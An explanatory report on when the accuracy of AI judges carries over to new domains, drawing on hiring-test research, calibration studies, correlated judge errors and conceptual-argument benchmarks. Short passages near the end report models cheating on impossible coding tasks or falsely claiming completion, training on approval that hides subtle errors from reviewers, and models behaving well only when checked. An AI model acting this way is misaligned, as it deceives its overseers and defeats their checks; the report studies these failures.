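Older specialized judges did much worse. Eight of them, including several versions of JudgeLM and Prometheus, scored between 13 and 40 per cent overall. A judge had to be right with the answers in both orders, and one that guessed at random each time would manage that on only a quarter of the pairs. Most of these judges did better than that, though they were still too unreliable to use. Tan and colleagues' description of the scores as far below random guessing is therefore a little unfair.

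Tan and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few difficult examples to improve the judges' reasoning, and cite earlier research in which such judges performed poorly on unfamiliar tasks. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adds that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the evaluators' biases and inconsistencies. If the ministry trained a judge on its drug reviewer's past decisions, the judge might learn to check dropout rates carefully and to trust any study with a large sample. Both habits could raise its score on drug trials, but the second would be dangerous in diet research.

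## When can a validation be carried to a new domain?

Suppose the ministry has tested an AI judge on 400 drug reports labelled by experts, and the judge's verdicts matched the experts' on 85 per cent. The ministry now wants to use the judge on diet reports without paying experts to label another 400. Employers have long faced a similar choice when they know that a test picks out good clerks in one office and must decide whether to trust it in another office or for another job. Psychologists have studied this question for about a century, with far more data than anyone has on AI judges.

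### One test for many jobs

The validity of a hiring test is the correlation between people's scores on it and their later job performance. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) explain in *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* that most psychologists from about 1925 into the 1970s believed validity depended on the workplace, because the same test for the same job seemed to work in one company and fail in another. They blamed subtle differences between workplaces that nobody could identify, so each employer had to run its own study.

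In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter tested a duller explanation, that the results differed mainly because of flaws in the studies, such as having too few workers. Their method, validity generalization, works roughly like this:

1. Collect the correlations from many studies of the same kind of test.
2. Calculate how much they would vary by luck alone, given the number of workers in each study.
3. Subtract that from the variation in the actual results.
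4. Correct the average for noisy ratings of job performance and for restriction of range.
5. If little variation is left, use the average to predict the test's validity in a new workplace, without a new study.

Correlations vary by chance from study to study more than most people expect. If the true correlation is r and a study has n workers, the standard error is about (1 − r²) / √(n − 1). For a true correlation of 0.20 and 100 workers, the standard error is about 0.10, so the observed correlation would fall between 0.01 and 0.39 in 95 per cent of studies. DeGeest and Schmidt describe 16 studies of a clerical test, with between 30 and 323 workers each. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and only half were statistically significant. Chance accounted for 98 per cent of the variation. After corrections, the average correlation was 0.32 and the standard deviation was only 0.01.

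Schmidt and his co-authors (1993) distinguish two claims. The stronger is that a test's validity for a given job doesn't really vary between workplaces. The weaker is that it varies so little that the test will be of some use in a new workplace. The stronger claim is less widely accepted, but an employer needs only the weaker one.

The US Department of Labor relied on this reasoning to use one test, the General Aptitude Test Battery, for jobs across the economy, according to the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989). The report's chapter *GATB Validities* reanalyses 755 studies of the test. The correlation for its cognitive part was between 0.11 and 0.30 in about half of all the studies, but in 85 per cent of the studies with more than 300 workers. This supports Schmidt and Hunter, because larger studies should agree more closely if much of the disagreement between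 studies is due to chance.

But some of the variation was real. In the older studies, the cognitive part had an average correlation of 0.34 for setting up machines and other precision work, but only 0.13 for loading and unloading them. Validity was also lower in newer studies. The dexterity part's average fell from 0.25 to 0.13, and changes in the types of job or in how employers measured performance didn't explain the drop. The Council's committee gave a lower estimate of the test's validity than the government did.

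### A correction that was too large

By 1998 the standard estimate for the validity of intelligence tests was 0.51. Part of that figure came from correcting for restriction of range. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that researchers had often corrected too much.

If a company hires only the top half of applicants on a test, the scores of the people it hires have about 60 per cent of the applicants' standard deviation. A correlation of 0.20 among those hired should then be corrected to about 0.32 to estimate the correlation among all applicants. In about 80 per cent of studies, however, researchers tested people who already worked for the company and had been chosen in some other way, such as by interview. If the interview correlates with the test at 0.5 or less, the employees' scores would keep at least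 90 per cent of the standard deviation, unless the company was extremely selective. The 0.20 should then be corrected to 0.22 at most. Researchers had calculated the correction from the first kind of study and applied it to both.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates. The last column gives the validity that a method should exceed in nine out of ten settings.

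| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in 9 of 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Intelligence test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

For intelligence tests, the estimate falls to 0.23 if we use only studies from this century. Critics reply that the range can be badly restricted even among existing workers. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but only if the company's old hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the test and the company hired no more than one applicant in ten. They doubt that many of the studies met both conditions.

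Even under the revised estimates, hiring tests carry over to new workplaces, contrary to the old belief that every workplace is different. But they carry over less well than psychologists thought, and by an amount that is hard to predict. Sackett and colleagues suggest thinking of the validity of structured interviews as 0.42 "plus or minus .24". They advise employers to consider the bottom of that range as well as the average, to search for studies of similar jobs, and to keep valuing local studies. They also found that methods designed for a particular job tend to predict performance better than general tests of ability or personality.

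### What AI judges share with hiring tests

The ministry could use Schmidt and Hunter's method on AI judges. Suppose it has tested one judge in eight areas of health research, with 100 labelled reports in each. Accuracy averages 85 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6 points between areas. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves 6² − 3.6² ≈ 23, so the judge's real accuracy varies between areas with a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. If diet research is like a random draw from the same kinds of area, there is roughly an 80 per cent chance that the judge's accuracy on it is between 79 and 91 per cent.

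That condition is doubtful, because the ministry probably tested the judge in areas with many large trials, where labels were easy to get, and those may be the easiest areas to judge. The correction for restricted range went wrong in a similar way, because researchers took it from studies that were not typical of the rest.

Validations are also harder to carry over for AI judges than for hiring tests. A weak correlation can be enough for an employer. If an intelligence test has a validity of 0.31, applicants who score one standard deviation above average will perform at about the 62nd percentile on average, which is useful to a company that hires thousands of people. But the ministry has to decide about each report. If half of the claims were true and a judge accepted half of all the claims, verdicts that correlated with the truth at 0.31 would be right only about 66 per cent of the time.

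The evidence on hiring tests also took decades to build up. Studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery ran from 1945 into the 1980s. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a change of settings or tools can also change a judge's results, as the earlier comparison of judges showed. No AI judge has hundreds of validation studies, and few people would still be using one by the time it had that many.

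### What has to stay the same

A domain shift is a difference between the cases on which a judge was validated and those on which it is used. Some shifts change a judge's accuracy by an amount that can be calculated without new labels. Suppose the judge is right on 95 per cent of drug reports about large trials and 70 per cent of those about small ones. If 60 per cent of the reports are about large trials, its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 = 85 per cent. If only 20 per cent are about large trials next year, and its accuracy on each kind stays the same, the ministry can expect 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75 per cent.

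This calculation assumes that, for a given case and a given score from the judge, the judged answer is equally likely to be right in both domains, even if the mixture of cases differs. The old domain must also contain cases like the new ones. If none of the drug reports was about what people choose to eat, reweighting them can't show how the judge handles such studies.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give a simple example of how the assumption can fail. A judge assigns a probability of 0.25 to half of the claims and 0.75 to the other half. These scores are perfectly calibrated on drug claims. The ministry then uses the judge in two new domains.

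| | First new domain | Second new domain |
|---|---|---|
| True claims among those scored 0.25 | 25% | 75% |
| True claims among those scored 0.75 | 75% | 25% |
| True claims overall | 50% | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first new domain, as before, 75 per cent of claims scored 0.75 are true, and 25 per cent of those scored 0.25. In the second, these shares are reversed. Calibration error here is the average gap between a score and the share of claims given that score that are true, so in the second domain it is ½ × |0.25 − 0.75| + ½ × |0.75 − 0.25| = 0.5. Checking only how often the judge gave each score, and what share of all the claims were true, would not reveal any difference between the two domains. But if the ministry accepted every claim scored 0.75 and rejected the rest, it would be right 75 per cent of the time in the first domain and 25 per cent in the second.

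A complete reversal is unlikely, but single cues can reverse, like the signs of infection that mean opposite things in adults and newborn babies.

### Why unlabelled cases aren't enough

Afrin and Shihab prove that unlabelled cases, such as the thousands of diet reports the ministry may have, can't guarantee to show whether the judge's scores still mean the same thing. Suppose all the new cases look identical and the judge gives them all the same score. The share of claims that are true could be 25 per cent or 75 per cent. The unlabelled cases would be the same either way, so any method of using them to correct the score must give the same answer. The best answer is 50 per cent, which is wrong by 25 points in both situations.

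The proof covers the worst case, when we know nothing about how the domains are related. But if a judge's chance of being right on each kind of case is the same in both domains, unlabelled cases from the new domain help, because we can use them to reweight the old ones. In a simulation that Afrin and Shihab designed to meet this assumption, reweighting improved the judges' average Brier score from 0.32 to 0.26.

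On real tasks, reweighting changed almost nothing. A simple program could nearly always identify a question's domain from its wording, so hardly any old cases resembled the new ones. The ministry would face the same problem if its drug reports were all about randomized trials and its diet reports were all about surveys.

### Carrying over a correction

Afrin and Shihab's main experiment tested whether a correction to a judge's scores carries over to a new domain. A judge that is overconfident about drug reports may also be overconfident about diet reports, and if so, the ministry could apply the same correction to both sets of scores.

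The researchers used 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, programming, summaries and yes-or-no questions. Small language models wrote the answers, 40 for each kind of task. The judge saw the question, the answer and a reference answer, and scored the answer's correctness from 0 to 1. They worked out a correction for one kind of task and applied it to another, 1,176 times in all.

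The study compared several types of correction. Temperature scaling raises the odds to a power. With a power of one half, for example, a score of 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75 per cent (odds of 3 to 1). Platt scaling also multiplies the odds by a constant, which moves all the scores up or all of them down. The table shows how often each correction made the Brier score worse on the new task, for the eight judges in the main part of the study.

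| | Correction from another task | Correction from 16 labels on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

In their summary, Afrin and Shihab contrast the 9 per cent with the 34 per cent, which exaggerates the value of local labels because the two figures come from different types of correction. For temperature scaling alone, the difference between 13 and 9 per cent could easily be due to chance. The 9 per cent is also based on only 64 combinations of judge and task, and local correction did harm in six of them.

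Platt scaling probably carries over badly because its constant term depends on how many answers were right in the old domain. If nearly all of those answers were wrong, the correction lowers every score, even when most answers in the new domain are right. In about a fifth of the cases, there was so little usable information to fit that the method gave almost every answer the same score.

The eight judges were also so bad that almost any correction would have helped. Their average Brier score was 0.41, while always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The best correction lowered their average only to about 0.24. The results for the other judges are more relevant to the ministry. The table gives average Brier scores with Platt scaling.

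| Judges | No correction | Correction from another task | Correction from 16 local labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small models | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Four somewhat larger models | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

For the better judges, a correction from another task did more harm than good on average, while 16 local labels still helped a lot. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only leading commercial model in the study, and the researchers tested each correction on just 24 answers per task. The judges also had reference answers, which the ministry won't have for most diet claims.

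Temperature scaling doesn't change how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. For the eight small models, a right answer outscored a wrong one only about 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Better calibration can even lead to worse decisions. Afrin and Shihab accepted only answers scored at least 0.5 and counted each answer they set aside as half an error. Under this rule, Platt scaling from other tasks raised the average penalty from 0.51 to 0.73 because it pushed many of the scores below 0.5.

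### Is a gap in accuracy a useful warning?

A ministry might use a simpler check, which is whether the share of true claims differs between the two fields. Afrin and Shihab call this difference the accuracy gap. If 80 per cent of the drug claims are true but only 40 per cent of the diet claims are, it seems risky to carry a correction from one field to the other.

The gap only weakly predicted the harm done by Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25, and the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.55. When a different model wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09. Using the same labels to measure both the gap and the harm would have inflated the correlation to 0.44, because chance errors in those labels would have affected both measurements.

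The ministry can't measure the gap without labelling some diet claims, and those labels have better uses, such as computing the judge's Brier score. With 16 local labels, that score was a more reliable warning of large errors after correction than the gap was, and this result held when a different model wrote the answers.

Afrin and Shihab also designed a test that uses the gap to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a carried-over correction has failed. The test hardly ever raises a false alarm, but it misses most bad corrections. In simulations, it detected none of them with 128 labels per domain and only 13 per cent with 1,024. A correction that passes the test may therefore still be bad.

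### Choosing judges for a new domain

Knowledge about when to trust each judge might carry over to a new domain even if the judge's scores don't. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that picks a new jury of AI judges for every text. For each of ten judges, they trained a program to predict from a text's length, complexity and topic whether that judge would agree with human raters. The system chooses the judges predicted to be most reliable for the text and averages their scores, weighted by predicted reliability.

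A validation could carry over to a new domain if the judges' weaknesses depend on general features of a text, such as its length. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as good as two other judges at checking whether short answers stuck to their sources, but much worse than they were at checking long ones. It might well have the same trouble with long diet reports.

To test this, Li and colleagues trained the system on all but one of their text collections and then used it on the one left out. The table shows how closely the scores matched the human ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

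| Collection left out | Chosen jury | Same jury for every text | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the answer relevant?** | | | |
| ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| **Does the summary stick to its source?** | | | |
| DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

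The chosen jury did best on six of the seven collections, although usually by a small margin. The best single judge is a demanding comparison, because it often differed between collections and nobody would know in advance which judge was best for a new one. On SummEval, however, the system would have done better to use the same jury throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that only some of the patterns the system learns carry over.

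The jury's advantage over the other options carried over much better than its level of performance did. On questions of relevance, its agreement with people ranged from 0.46 to 0.92. A ministry that had seen only the HotpotQA result would have expected much higher agreement on MS MARCO than it got, even though the chosen jury was the best option on both. The collections were also fairly alike, since all were summaries or answers based on documents. Deciding whether a diet study chose a fair comparison group differs more from these tasks than they do from each other.

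### Where people expect AI to succeed

Officials often decide where to use a model by trying it on a few examples and guessing what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these guesses. Participants estimated how likely an AI model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

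For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were fairly predictable. A program trained on their judgments predicted that people would change their minds 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. People also seemed to assume that a model that fails an easy question will fail a hard one.

These would be sensible guesses about a person, but they can be wrong about an AI model. In one example, people who saw a model solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In another, the model correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped, but failed on a problem with almost the same wording.

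People may get worse results from a more capable model. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. People notice that the first model is limited and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. They see the second solve an advanced problem, so they give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, it gets a third of the questions wrong.

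Vafa and colleagues found some evidence of this among real models. They combined their program's estimates of people's expectations with the answers of eight models. When wrong answers mattered no more than right ones, people's expectations were most accurate for GPT-4, the most capable of the eight. When people would rely on a model only if they were 99 per cent sure of it, their expectations were least accurate for GPT-4, but all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, so the order could easily be due to chance. The models are also old, and people have since had more time to learn what AI is bad at.

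The individual failures are still a good reason for the ministry not to rely on a demonstration. An official who watches a judge spot a subtle statistical error in a diet study will probably assume it can also spot a wrong sample size. The ministry should test the judge on some of the tasks that everyone expects to be easy for it.

### What a local check costs

If a validation can't safely be carried over, the ministry needs expert labels for diet reports. How many it needs depends on how precisely it has to know the judge's accuracy. If the judge's real accuracy is p and experts label n randomly chosen reports, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). The table shows this margin for a judge that is right 85 per cent of the time, and the expert time needed if each label takes half an hour.

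| Labelled reports | Margin of error | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | ±17 points | 8 hours |
| 50 | ±10 points | 25 hours |
| 200 | ±5 points | 100 hours |
| 800 | ±2.5 points | 400 hours |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, but a small check is enough to catch a very inaccurate judge. Suppose the ministry labels 50 reports and accepts the judge if it gets at least 40 right. A judge with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would pass about once in 450 attempts. One with an accuracy of 75 per cent would pass about a quarter of the time, and one with 85 per cent would fail about one time in eight. The ministry would need about 370 labels to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a judge with 85 per cent accuracy is above 80 per cent.

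The ministry can manage with fewer labels if it combines the local check with the judge's record in other areas. In the example of the eight health areas, it expected an accuracy of 85 per cent in a new area, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If the judge then gets 38 of 50 diet reports right, or 76 per cent, the standard error of that result is about 6 points. Weighting each figure by its precision gives an estimate of between 81 and 82 per cent. This again assumes that diet research resembles the other areas. If the ministry doubts that, it should give the record from those areas less weight.

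Researchers often check AI judges on small samples. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used an AI judge to compare answers to questions about engineering and cooking. They checked it against three people on 60 items in each domain. The judge agreed with the people 62 to 80 per cent of the time, and the people agreed with one another 69 to 77 per cent of the time. Checking both domains was good practice, but with 60 items the margin of error is about 12 points, so the judge could be noticeably worse than a person. They also used the judge to compare summaries, but report no such check for that task.

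The ministry could reuse its labelled reports whenever it changed models, as long as it kept them secret so that developers couldn't train on them. It should choose the reports at random from those the judge will see, since a judge may do better on reports picked as clear examples. Random selection is difficult in diet research because experts can label only the claims whose answers they know, and the judge may find those easier than the rest.

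## Trusting AI judges where no answers can be checked

Experts can label diet claims that large trials have settled, but the ministry also has to answer questions that research alone can't settle. Suppose it wants an AI judge to assess a report arguing that a tax on sugary drinks would be unfair, because poorer people spend a larger share of their income on these drinks. Research could show who pays the tax and whose health improves, but not how large a health gain would make up for the extra burden on the poor.

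*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody has access to the right answer or to an accepted method of finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Most questions in philosophy are conceptual, as are some in policy, law and AI safety research.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research from work where improvement can be measured with a number, and from normal science, where researchers can check much of the work with experiments and proofs. He bases the distinction on how people can evaluate the work, not on the thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, was a great conceptual advance, but other physicists could test it. In philosophy, evaluators can only think and argue, and Carlsmith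 considers the human record at this fairly weak because so many disagreements persist.

### The argument for trust

Someone might still argue for using an AI judge on the tax report:

1. The judge is accurate in mathematics, code and other fields where people can check the answers.
2. Judging conceptual arguments draws on the same abilities.
3. Nothing in the new domain brings a new bias.
4. So the judge is probably about as accurate in the new domain.

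The first premise is easy to test, and for many tasks it is true of the best judges. But benchmark questions nearly always have answers, so they don't show what a model does when it can't find one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of its attempts GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. These models were writing code rather than judging it, but a judge might also invent a verdict on a question that has no clear answer.

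The second premise is plausible because mathematicians and philosophers both look for counterexamples and for steps that don't follow. But the argument fails if judging conceptual arguments requires an important ability that mathematics and code don't test. To find out whether it does, researchers need a way to score judgments about conceptual questions without knowing the answers.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

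Cooper and colleagues' solution was to rate arguments. It is hard to say whether a sugar tax is unfair, but much easier to see that "the tax would raise little money" is a weak objection to raise with someone who supports the tax only for health reasons. Their dataset, LMCA, began with 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as philosophy, politics and AI safety. Six people rated critiques from 0 to 1, both overall and on several qualities, including clarity and how central the criticized point was.

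One text is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only describes what someone believes. A better critique is that the second premise contains a hidden "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and called it "excellent".

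To see how far experts can agree, four to six people rated each of 52 critiques separately and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. They reduced nearly all their large disagreements to 0.3 or less, and only three stayed large. In one case, they largely agreed on how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. However, these raters worked together and shared a rubric, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated nearly the whole dataset. A model with a high score may therefore have learned what this group finds convincing.

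### Do the same abilities help?

Cooper and colleagues compared how models and experts ranked critiques of the same text. If a model puts two critiques in the wrong order, its error is the gap between the experts' ratings of them. GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.146 for the older GPT-4o and 0.173 for random ratings. Newer and larger models generally had lower errors, which supports the second premise.

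Another result seems to count against skill carrying over between fields. Developers train models' step-by-step reasoning, or "thinking", mainly on mathematics and code. In ten pairs of models, one with thinking and one without, thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was about 0.001. Cooper and colleagues suspect that this training doesn't generalize to conceptual questions.

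This comparison shows that extra thinking did little for these 2025 models. It doesn't show that they had learned nothing useful from mathematics. In several pairs, both versions were the same model with thinking switched on or off, so the training could have improved both. The versions without thinking also wrote out an analysis before giving their ratings.

More recent scores partly support the premise. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines an enlarged version of LMCA with a test of consistency and a set of decision-theory questions that have right answers. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91, and scores had risen steadily since late 2024. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, helped to develop the index.) But Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each led their company's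 models on many other benchmarks but not on this one. General ability carries over, but it isn't a reliable guide for choosing between strong models.

Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, and that even an ideal judge would probably get only about 85. This is mainly because experts don't agree perfectly.

### Badly argued but well written

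The third premise, that the new domain brings no new bias, is the hardest to defend. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how the model Qwen 3.6-27B rated critiques that an expert had scored at 0.1 or less. Qwen gave 0.9 or more to 29 per cent of the 58 critiques written by AI models, but to 10 per cent of the 42 written by people. It may have scored fluent, confident writing highly even when the reasoning was poor.

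A judge could have this habit and still do well on JudgeBench, where the two answers in each pair are similar in style. Another possible explanation is that the AI-written critiques are unusually good at fooling AI judges. The dataset's creators used AI judges to help select these critiques, and kept some because those judges overrated them.

Training on expert ratings seemed to fix the problem, as the model then gave none of the bad critiques a score of 0.9 or more. In one longer training run, 262 rated critiques were enough to cut its ranking error on new critiques from 0.11 to 0.05, and the error fell almost as far on Mandarin translations. A few hundred expert ratings from the field itself can therefore help, even in philosophy. But the model learns to agree with the expert, including about anything the expert gets wrong.

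Training an AI model on human approval can also create biases that people can't see. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the model learns to avoid the mistakes its reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss. If officials reward a model for policy reports that persuade them, its later reports may contain fewer obvious errors and just as many subtle ones. The officials can't tell how many subtle errors remain by reading the reports carefully.

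### Law students and AI judges

When answers can't be checked, people often evaluate a judge by whether it agrees with experts or with other judges. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of agreement in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to predict and explain the ruling. A good explanation had to cover four steps: whether the state had interfered with free expression, whether it acted lawfully, whether its aim was legitimate, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society.

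Three senior law students compared explanations for 22 cases with the court's own reasoning, and three AI judges followed the same procedure. Each AI judge matched the students 96 to 98 per cent of the time on whether an explanation covered a step in that reasoning. The table shows the results for thoroughness, rated from 1 to 5. The first two figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

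| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the AI judges | 0.41 |
| Agreement among the law students | 0.09 |
| Correlation with the students' average: GPT-5.5 | 0.33 |
| Correlation with the students' average: DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.24 |
| Correlation with the students' average: Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.16 |

Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges were reliable but not valid, because they shared a pattern of their own instead of tracking human judgment. They may be right, but noise could explain much of the result. The students mostly gave scores of 4 or 5 and were within a point of one another 87 per cent of the time. With so little variation, small differences between students were enough to make alpha very low.

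If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. Correcting for this raises GPT-5.5's correlation to roughly 0.7 and Claude's to roughly 0.3. These figures are very uncertain because the study is small, but GPT-5.5's scores could still reflect much the same thing as the students' scores. The students and the AI judges also agreed on which of three sets of instructions had produced the best explanations. The study is a good reason not to take agreement among AI judges as proof of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the judges were wrong.

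It also gives an example of an ability the second premise leaves out. In a case about printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, the court accepted that printouts could hide messages from outside and that staff couldn't reasonably check them all. GPT-5.4 knew the legal test but missed this practical point. An AI judge that had practised only on mathematics might well miss it too.

### How many opinions is a panel worth?

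Agreement among judges is strong evidence only if their mistakes are independent. If nine judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

The errors of real AI judges are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on about 1,000 items with known labels. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item. A unanimous verdict could therefore have been wrong as much as 15 per cent of the time (51 out of 341), although some of the 51 items may have had faulty labels.

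A simple formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In this study ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.5.

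*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for e-commerce data, where 21 combinations of models and instructions were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a model from a different family therefore helps more than adding another from the same family. The panel was still more accurate than any of its members.

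Asking one model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between a model's repeated verdicts on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Predictions of a jury's accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by about 8 percentage points, while those that allowed for the correlation were off by less than one. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either.

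All these researchers had the correct answers, so they could tell shared knowledge from shared mistakes. The ministry couldn't do this for the tax report. If nine judges agreed that the argument was sound, they might all be right, or they might all have accepted the same bad point. The ministry would learn more from disagreement, since at least one judge would have to be wrong.

### Consistency, sub-questions and later answers

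A judge's consistency can also be checked without labels. The Conceptual Reasoning Index includes 567 hand-checked tests of whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a judge that rates a tax as more likely to be both unfair and unpopular than to be unfair has made a mistake, because the first can't be true without the second. People make the same mistake when they say that Linda, a woman described to them as politically active, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

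The ministry can also swap the order of two reports and see whether the verdict changes. Among the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested most fully, those that changed their verdicts more often were much less accurate, with a correlation of −0.96. The eight ranged from a tiny model to much larger ones, so swapping is an easy way to reject weak judges but probably not a way to choose among the best. As with other silver standards, passing the test is only weak evidence by itself that a judge is accurate.

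A third approach is to break a question into parts and check the ones that have answers. The ministry could check whether the tax report quotes household surveys correctly and whether its conclusion follows from its premises. That would catch factual and logical errors, but not a bad judgment about how much unfairness matters.

In Newcomb's problem, from decision theory, you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Questions about what a particular theory recommends have right answers, but philosophers disagree about whether to take the thousand. Epoch AI describes a benchmark that separates the two kinds of question, with 407 that have objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude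 Fable 5 got 98 per cent of the first kind right, but that every model they tested was still well below the estimated ceiling for judging arguments.

Some policy questions can be checked later. The ministry could ask the judge how far the tax will cut sales and score the forecast in two years, which would reveal overconfidence or a habit of expecting too little change. But a correct forecast doesn't guarantee good reasoning. In the human-rights study, GPT-5.4's explanations were rated about equally thorough whether its prediction was right (4.27 on average) or wrong (4.20). The court had found a violation in 77 per cent of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have been about as accurate as GPT-5.4. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions was also almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk.

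In ethics, we never get a later answer to check a judgment against. Carlsmith notes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that we can watch moral opinion change over time, but we can't tell from the change whether the new opinion is right. Some ethical questions may have no answer that every rational being would accept. In that case, the ministry would need a judge that reasons about fairness in a way people would endorse on reflection, and tests in mathematics can't show whether a judge does this.

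### From easy cases to hard ones

Researchers can also test whether a judge stays accurate as questions get harder. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers only at the first two. Researchers train a model on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level three. The test would detect a judge whose accuracy falls steadily with difficulty, but not one that fails only where nobody can check. It would also mislead researchers if the model behaved well only when it expected them to check its work.

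Planted errors allow tests on material closer to philosophy. Carlsmith suggests writing subtly bad philosophical arguments, finding people who can't see the mistakes, and checking whether they can with AI help. The ministry could do the same by inserting a false step into a sound report about the tax. A judge that missed the step would fail, but one that found it would have shown only that it can detect the kinds of mistake people think to plant. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI models to make other kinds. For instance, an AI model doing research might put the purpose of a secret test in its file name, where the model being tested could read it.

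These methods matter most for research on AI safety, which developers hope to hand over to AI models. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic because he thinks AI can first take over the experimental part, which people are fairly good at evaluating, and then run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge the conceptual part. He argues that this isn't circular, since people could likewise build an AI that can do physics without doing a lot of physics themselves.

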